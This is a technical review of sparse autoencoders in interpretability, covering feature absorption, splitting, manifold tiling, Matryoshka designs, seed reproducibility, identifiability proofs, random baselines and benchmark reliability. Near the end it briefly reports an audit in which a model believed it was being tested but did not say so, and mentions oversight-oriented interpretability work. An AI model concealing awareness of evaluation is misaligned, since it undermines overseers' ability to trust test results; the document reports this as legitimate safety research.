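Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data containing the general and specific features at these frequencies, plus two independent features. The SAE learned the absorbing solution. When all four features occurred independently, it recovered them perfectly. In that case the specific feature often appeared without the general one, so an atom that combined the two would have fitted those inputs badly.

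For independent features, a combination needs an additional latent, which a wider SAE can provide. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent for red triangles beside those for "red" and "triangle". Such a latent competes with one for a feature that the dictionary still lacks. With the loss ‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁ and features of size 1, the savings for each occurrence are

missing feature: (1 − λ/2)²

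combination: 0.59λ − λ²/4.

At λ = 0.1, these are 0.90 and 0.056, so a latent is better used on the combination if the combination occurs more than 16 times as often as the missing feature. At λ = 0.5, it needs to occur only 2.4 times as often. As an SAE grows, the features it still lacks become rarer, while some combinations remain frequent. More of the new latents should therefore go to combinations, especially when the penalty is strong.

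### A condition on optimal dictionaries

Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) generalises the result about absorption. It proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another latent is, unless their atoms are identical. The theorem applies to the L1 objective with non-negative weights and unit-length atoms, and it assumes the best possible codes rather than those a particular encoder produces.

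A small change to the dictionary shows why. Call the general latent the parent and the specific one the child, and let θ be the angle between their atoms. Suppose we add a small multiple ε of the parent's atom to the child's. The child now supplies part of what the parent supplied, so the parent's weight can fall by ε per unit of the child's weight. Rescaling the child's new atom to length one raises the child's weight by about ε cos θ per unit. The reconstruction stays the same, and the L1 norm falls by about ε(1 − cos θ) per unit.

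The obstacle is any input where the child is active and the parent is not, because the parent's weight would become negative. One can prevent this by adding a constant to the parent's weight on every input and correcting for it in the bias vector b. The constant has to be ε times M, the child's largest activation while the parent is off, and it adds to the penalty on every input. The change therefore lowers the loss unless

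1 − cos θ ≤ M / (the child's average activation over all inputs).

If the child never fires without the parent, M is zero, and the condition holds only when the two atoms point in the same direction. Dorrell's full condition tests each latent against all the others together. The condition here is the form it takes for a single pair when some inputs activate neither latent.

Dorrell's example has one latent for dogs and another for labradors. Splitting replaces the dog latent with one for each breed. Absorption turns it into a latent for dogs that aren't labradors. In both cases, the latents no longer fire together, so each can be active while the other is off, which makes the condition easy to meet. So a lack of nested latents in an SAE is no evidence that the network itself lacks general and specific concepts.

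Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model. On text like its training data, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers, for which it had not been optimized.

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
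|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Violations increase unevenly with distance from layer 8, and a few latents account for many of them. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs share one parent. On the training layer, that parent latent fires on some of the first 40 tokens of a text and almost never later. At layer 6 it fires on all 40, so other latents that respond only near the start of a text never fire without it.

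The same thing happens with unfamiliar text. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it fires so widely that it is always active when a latent for words like "as" is active. The two latents form a hierarchy only because this text is unlike the SAE's training data.

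Passing the test is weaker evidence than it appears from the 14 million pairs. Suppose a child fires on 5% of tokens with an activation of 1, so its average activation is 0.05. If the atoms are perpendicular, passing takes only one token where the child has an activation of 0.05 and the parent is off. The test catches strict hierarchies but misses a child that fires with its parent 99% of the time.

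### Concepts that form a curve

Splitting can occur without a hierarchy when a concept varies continuously. Days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle in a model's activations. Suppose the circle has radius 1, and the SAE places its atoms evenly around it and combines them with non-negative weights. Four atoms are enough to reproduce every point exactly, but more atoms reduce the L1 norm of the weights.

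| Atoms | Average L1 norm | Arc on which each atom is active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 180° |
| 8 | 1.05 | 90° |
| 16 | 1.01 | 45° |

The average approaches 1 but never reaches it, so another doubling always raises it a little. Each atom covers a shorter stretch of the circle, and no atom represents the whole concept. In the extreme, this leads back to one atom per data point.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling. They found manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces, for days, years, colours and temperatures in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Moving an activation along one of these manifolds changed the model's output smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses them.

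They contrast tiling with capture, in which a small, fixed group of atoms spans the space containing the manifold and is used for every point on it. A circle lies in a plane, so two atoms are enough to capture it if their weights can be negative. Once an SAE has more atoms than this available for a manifold, it can use different groups for different points.

To see which of the two occurs, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as activation dimensions, and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. On average, accuracy kept improving as they used more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired for years with a particular last digit and others that fired for a particular decade. The SAEs preserved the geometry but split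 it across many partly redundant latents.

These results don't establish how much of the fragmentation comes from width. In the experiment with artificial manifolds, all SAEs had 512 latents and only the number of active ones varied. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, and allowing more added redundant atoms.

Latents that cover different parts of a manifold can also be grouped after training. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tend to fire together or exclude each other, adjusting for how often each fires. They recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour, and found an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the directions of the atoms didn't identify the groups, because atoms for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. They regard the method as a workaround, since latents that respond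 to several things blur the groups.

Fragmentation can have other causes. Mencattini and colleagues studied SAEs for vision models, which divide an image into small patches. Neighbouring patches of a single object often activated different latents, and the latent for "grass" might not activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn. They attribute this to the objective, which treats patches as independent. Shuffling an image's patches together with their codes doesn't change the loss, so the objective doesn't favour a coherent region over scattered pieces.

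Their alternative splits each patch's code into a part that should match neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. On artificial data, it recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, its latents matched whole regions more closely but reconstructed fine detail somewhat less well. Changing the objective reduced fragmentation in this case, while narrowing the dictionary would not have addressed the cause.

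### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, with their extra reconstructions from only the first latents in the list, to protect general concepts.

The "starts with S" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent comes first, and the smallest reconstruction uses only that latent. If the latent doesn't fire on "short", this reconstruction misses both features and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if it fires. Absorption would reduce the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, or about 0.06 at λ = 0.1, so it no longer lowers the total loss. Dorrell's theorem doesn't rule out the resulting hierarchy, because the theorem applies to the ordinary objective.

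Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each specific feature appeared only alongside its general one. In an ordinary SAE, the general latents switched off when a specific one fired, but in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed on, and its atoms closely matched the true features. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and were better at detecting and removing concepts, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. As width increased, their performance on such tasks often held steady or improved, while other types of SAE got worse.

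The protection works only when a cut-off falls between the general latent and the specific one, so that some reconstruction includes the first without the second. If both lie between the same two cut-offs, the usual incentive to absorb remains. Bussmann and colleagues also describe a version that draws the cut-offs at random for each batch, which should separate such pairs some of the time. A rare general concept is still at a disadvantage, because the early places go to the latents that reduce the error most across all inputs.

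Ordering latents from general to specific also doesn't suit every kind of concept. A circle of weekdays, for example, has no obvious general latent. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among the five types that, on average, spread manifolds over too many latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

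### Whether any width is the right one

If a network used a fixed list of basic features, an SAE would have a natural width, with one latent per feature. Leask (2025) tested two implications of this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*: a wide enough SAE should be complete, and its latents should not break down into simpler ones.

Stitching tests completeness by moving latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. Some latents improve the reconstruction when added, so they carry information that the narrower SAE lacked. Others only work as replacements for existing latents. According to Bussmann and colleagues, when the width doubles, only about a third of the wider SAE's latents represent new concepts. At that rate, going from 16,384 latents to 32,768 would add about 11,000 new ones. The other 22,000 or so would cover what the narrower SAE's 16,384 covered, with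 fewer active at a time.

For the second test, Leask trained another SAE on the atoms of the first, treating each atom as a signal. Many atoms were sums of simpler ones, which often resembled latents of a narrower SAE. Chanin and colleagues cite a latent for Einstein that broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". So narrow SAEs miss concepts, but widening them produces latents that combine several concepts.

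Narrow SAEs also produce distortion. Dorrell shows that if a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal atom for dogs tilts towards the labrador direction, even if the network represents the two along perpendicular directions. The general latent then carries some of the specific concept, whereas in a wide SAE a specific latent carries some of the general one.

These tests don't prove that networks have no basic features, since a different method might find them. BeFOND gained more from extra atoms than standard SAEs did, so the best width can depend on the training method.

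Leask advises choosing the width to suit the task. One public SAE for Gemma-2-2B has one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a small l. This split is useful for studying how the model handles capital letters, but a single latent would be more convenient for studying spelling. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found that two latents together could still detect the letter well.

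## Whether learned features are reproducible and useful

Someone who names a latent after what it responds to may be relying on any of three claims. The first is that the code fits, so that Dz is close to the activation x. The second is that the code is reproducible, so that retraining the SAE would give the same atoms and active latents. The third and strongest is that the network uses these features to compute its output. A good fit doesn't guarantee reproducibility, and a feature can appear in every training run without the network using it.

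### Training the same SAE twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine (the inner product after scaling to length one). They did this separately for the encoder directions and the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

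Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared 42%. Most of the remaining latents were paired with ones that were nearly unrelated to them.

Adding training runs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted well where the latent fired. The latent paired with it in a second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but a single run evidently misses features that a person would find meaningful.

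The overlap fell as the SAEs got wider and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more reproducible than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Longer training may not be enough to make features reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the subtitle *Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers can achieve consistent features and should routinely report consistency, because otherwise they have to interpret every newly trained SAE from scratch. They measure consistency as the average cosine between paired atoms, with no threshold, and found a value of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M.

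An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't contradict a shared fraction of 42%. If half the pairs matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. The two studies' results do conflict on TopK, which was among the most consistent of the seven types that Song and colleagues compared. They tuned each type for the highest agreement between runs, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to an ordinary SAE's. The studies also used activations from different places in the network.

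Consistency depends strongly on how often a latent fires:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Rare features are one of the main reasons to train a wide SAE, and they are the least reproducible.

Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to explain the consistency of TopK SAEs. But the theorem assumes a perfect fit, and the version they use requires more than 10⁶⁰ signals for 4,096 atoms and k = 10. It therefore can't explain why SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, which still leave some error, agree with each other as well as they do.

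### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Song and colleagues also propose agreement between runs as a stand-in for recovery of the true atoms, which nobody can measure on a real model. In their synthetic tests, the two rose together during training, but agreement was lower than recovery when the SAE had surplus atoms. With 80 true atoms in the data and 160 in the SAE, the match with the true atoms was 0.95 but the match between runs was only 0.77, because each run found the true atoms and filled the remaining places differently.

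Separate training runs can also share mistakes. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained ordinary SAEs on data with 100 true atoms, some much more common than others. The features from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true atoms. Absorption is a plausible example of a shared mistake, since the objective rewards the same wrong combination of atoms in every run.

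As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose extending the Matryoshka idea by allowing a cut-off after every latent, so that each latent has its own place in the order. On the synthetic data, this raised the match with the true atoms to 0.81 and the match between runs to 0.66. On Gemma-2-2B, the first thousand or so latents were more consistent than in a Matryoshka SAE, but average consistency over all 4,096 was lower.

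*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs can recover the same subspace in different runs without recovering the same features. For example, if weekdays are represented on a circle, two runs could learn the same plane for the circle but share neither of the two atoms that span it. Finding the plane is enough to remove all information about weekdays, but it gives no basis for naming the individual latents.

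The same study pooled the features from several runs and built new SAEs from those that kept reappearing. After tuning, the SAEs with more stable features also explained more of the variance.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Even if every run found the same dictionary, the codes could differ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves this using a dictionary with four atoms in one plane, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The signal (3, 3) can be written as 3 times the sum of the first two atoms or 2.24 times the sum of the other two. Two encoders with this dictionary can therefore fit the signal equally well without sharing any active latents. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them.

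The restricted isometry property (RIP) would rule out this ambiguity, but it has to hold for every support. Two codes with 40 atoms each can involve 80 atoms between them, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 10¹⁷⁰ supports of that size. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for supports that occur in the data. For any two independent signals, their approximate RIP requires the usual inequality only for weights on the atoms active in either code. Two atoms can be nearly identical without violating this condition, as long as they never appear together in such a set of active atoms.

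Suppose two SAEs meet this condition and both reconstruct every activation with a squared error of at most ε. Nelson and colleagues prove that their atoms and codes then match, up to order and sign, apart from differences that shrink to zero as ε does. The data must also be varied enough that any two atoms sometimes occur apart and each atom is sometimes the only one that two signals share. In the earlier example, two planes shared only one atom, so their crossing fixed its direction.

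The weights within each support must vary too. The original proof assumed only one varied batch of signals per support. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that this assumption was too weak, because the signals in the batch must also share a support in the second SAE. They repaired the proof by strengthening the assumption.

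To estimate how well a dictionary meets the condition, they compute a score for a set S:

score = average over atoms dᵢ in S of the sum of ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩² over the other atoms in S.

For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the expected score is 79/768, or 0.10. A TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and including the score in the training loss lowered it to 0.11. But a low score doesn't confirm the condition, because the score is an average and the theorem depends on the worst case. If 78 atoms were perpendicular to all the others and the remaining two were identical, the score would be only 0.025, yet the weight could be split between the two copies in any way.

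The experiments added three changes to a TopK SAE one at a time: negative weights, the score as a penalty, and a five-step encoder modelled on LISTA. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. Agreement here is the number of latents active in both runs' codes for the same signal, divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Agreement, synthetic | Error, synthetic | Agreement, Pythia | Error, Pythia |
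|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.447 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative weights | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

Negative weights helped on the synthetic data partly because about half the true weights were negative, and plain TopK can't represent those without extra atoms. The effect of changing the encoder is more informative. Agreement rose from 0.487 to 0.914 when Nelson and colleagues ran orthogonal matching pursuit on the dictionaries learned with negative weights. The dictionaries were already good, so the one-pass encoder was the main obstacle, and the five-step encoder removed it.

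On Pythia, the same encoder gave the best fit and the least reproducible codes. Agreement fell from 0.526 to 0.375, which means two runs shared about 22 of their 40 active latents instead of 28. The atoms also became less consistent. Codes from orthogonal matching pursuit agreed less than the SAEs' own codes in every version. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation. In their view, the encoder can represent good codes, but training doesn't reliably arrive at the same ones. The amortisation gap therefore can't fully explain the instability.

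The most reproducible codes on Pythia came from the version that only allowed negative weights. The penalty made the codes from matching pursuit more consistent but made those from the SAE's encoder less consistent. On the vision model DINOv2, it made both more consistent. None of these SAEs meets the theorem's assumption of a tiny error, because on Pythia they all missed about 15–18% of the energy in the activations.

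Another approach is to change the network instead of the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe work that trains a language model together with an SAE while keeping the atoms close to perpendicular, which makes the codes easier to identify. The resulting features belong to the altered model, which may not represent things the way the original did.

### Comparing trained SAEs with random ones

If an SAE's scores come from the features it has learned, an SAE with random parts should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training three restricted versions:

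- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents, of which 160 are active on average. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs its input, where 1 is perfect. Probing is the accuracy with a single latent, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing is the RAVEL score.

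| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing. Across several layers, models and types of SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

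The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the atom can still learn a great deal. Raising the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum from 0.6 to about 0.3, and the scores fell only modestly, to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing.

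A similar caution applies to interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict from a description when a latent fires. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88, but the encoder determines when a latent fires, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Learning therefore matters for this test, but an SAE can score well without learning the right atoms.

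The study's synthetic experiment is stronger evidence that an SAE can fit the data well without learning the right features. The data had 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When the features varied in frequency as they do in practice, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, so the features could be recovered from the data, at least in this simpler case. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

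### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. A good metric should give nearly the same score when repeated on the same SAE, better scores as an SAE trains, and higher scores to SAEs that recover more of the ground truth.

Two metrics performed so badly that Chanin advises against using either. Spurious correlation removal trains a biased classifier, for example one that confuses profession with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears after switching off the latents linked to gender. Chanin tested a synthetic version on 35 trained SAEs and on a perfect one that contained the true features and their exact weights. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off latents harms one classifier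 without harming related ones. At its usual setting, its score barely correlated with how well an SAE recovered the true atoms. When it switched off 50 latents or more, the score fell as training went on.

The most reliable metric was a form of probing with 113 datasets. On one public SAE, a difference of 0.004 in single-latent accuracy was enough to exceed the noise from repeating the test. The older version, with five datasets, needed a difference of 0.035. In the random-baseline study, the gap in probing between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029, which is too small for a single run of the older test to detect reliably. The frozen encoder's deficit of 0.083 is well outside the noise.

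Training noise is another problem. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish differences between the designs from variation between seeds and between stages of training. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, and good reconstruction doesn't establish that the features are right. On several of the other 27 metrics, the best design was different for each seed. A small improvement reported from one training run may therefore be due to luck.

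### Whether the network uses a feature

Barez and colleagues suggest three tests for whether a feature matters to the network. A feature is necessary if removing it makes the matching behaviour disappear, sufficient if activating it alone produces that behaviour, and specific if it affects only the concept it is named after. The latent for "short" that had absorbed "starts with S" partly passes the test of necessity but fails on specificity, since it carries both the word and its first letter.

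An intervention can also succeed with atoms that the network doesn't use as units. The RAVEL test learns which latents to swap between two inputs, and swapping a group of latents can change the activation along the relevant direction even if no single atom points that way. This may be why the soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained one. A successful edit therefore shows that the network responds to the combined change, but not that it computes with the individual latents.

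Nelson and colleagues argue that if two runs give different mechanisms for the same behaviour, they can't both be correct. This holds if the network has one true list of features. If it uses a plane or a curve instead, two different sets of atoms can both describe that plane or curve accurately, even though the network uses neither set.

### What SAEs are useful for

When someone already knows the concept and has labelled examples, simpler methods usually work better. According to Chanin's summary of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), classifiers built on a few SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations. This held even when labels were scarce or wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data, where a sparse description might be expected to help. Logistic regression can fit whichever direction best separates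 the labelled examples, but a classifier built on SAE latents is limited to those the SAE has already learned.

Results are similar for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. On the AxBench benchmark, which Chanin also cites, SAE latents did worse than both a written instruction and the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case at Anthropic where simple steering worked better than more complex methods for studying whether a model knew it was being tested. Choosing latents more carefully might narrow the gap. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) includes preliminary work that uses features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer the model.

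The best argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labels, so researchers have to choose the concept in advance. Bhalla and colleagues instead came across a range of degrees of uncertainty in scientific text by grouping latents. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend supervised methods for specific concepts and treat SAEs as tools for exploration. Reproducibility matters less for exploration, because researchers can form a hypothesis from a latent found in a single run, then test it with new examples, probes and interventions.

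An SAE is much weaker evidence that a concept is absent from a model than that it is present. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. But if about a third of the latents in one run are missing from eight others, researchers who find no latent for deception may only have needed to train with another seed.

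The leading interpretability teams have become less committed to complete lists of features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking models into interpretable components towards detecting and explaining misbehaviour. One reason is urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. These shifts don't mean that SAEs are useless. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still calls them "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant.

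Activations can also be described in text instead of a sparse code, so there is no dictionary of atoms to match between runs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is faithful.

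Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, questions whether researchers need a learned dictionary. According to the essay, superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing units in an influential early image model, and ordinary design improvements make 99–100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the broader claim about neural networks a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could study the network's own units directly and would have much less reason to use an overcomplete dictionary.
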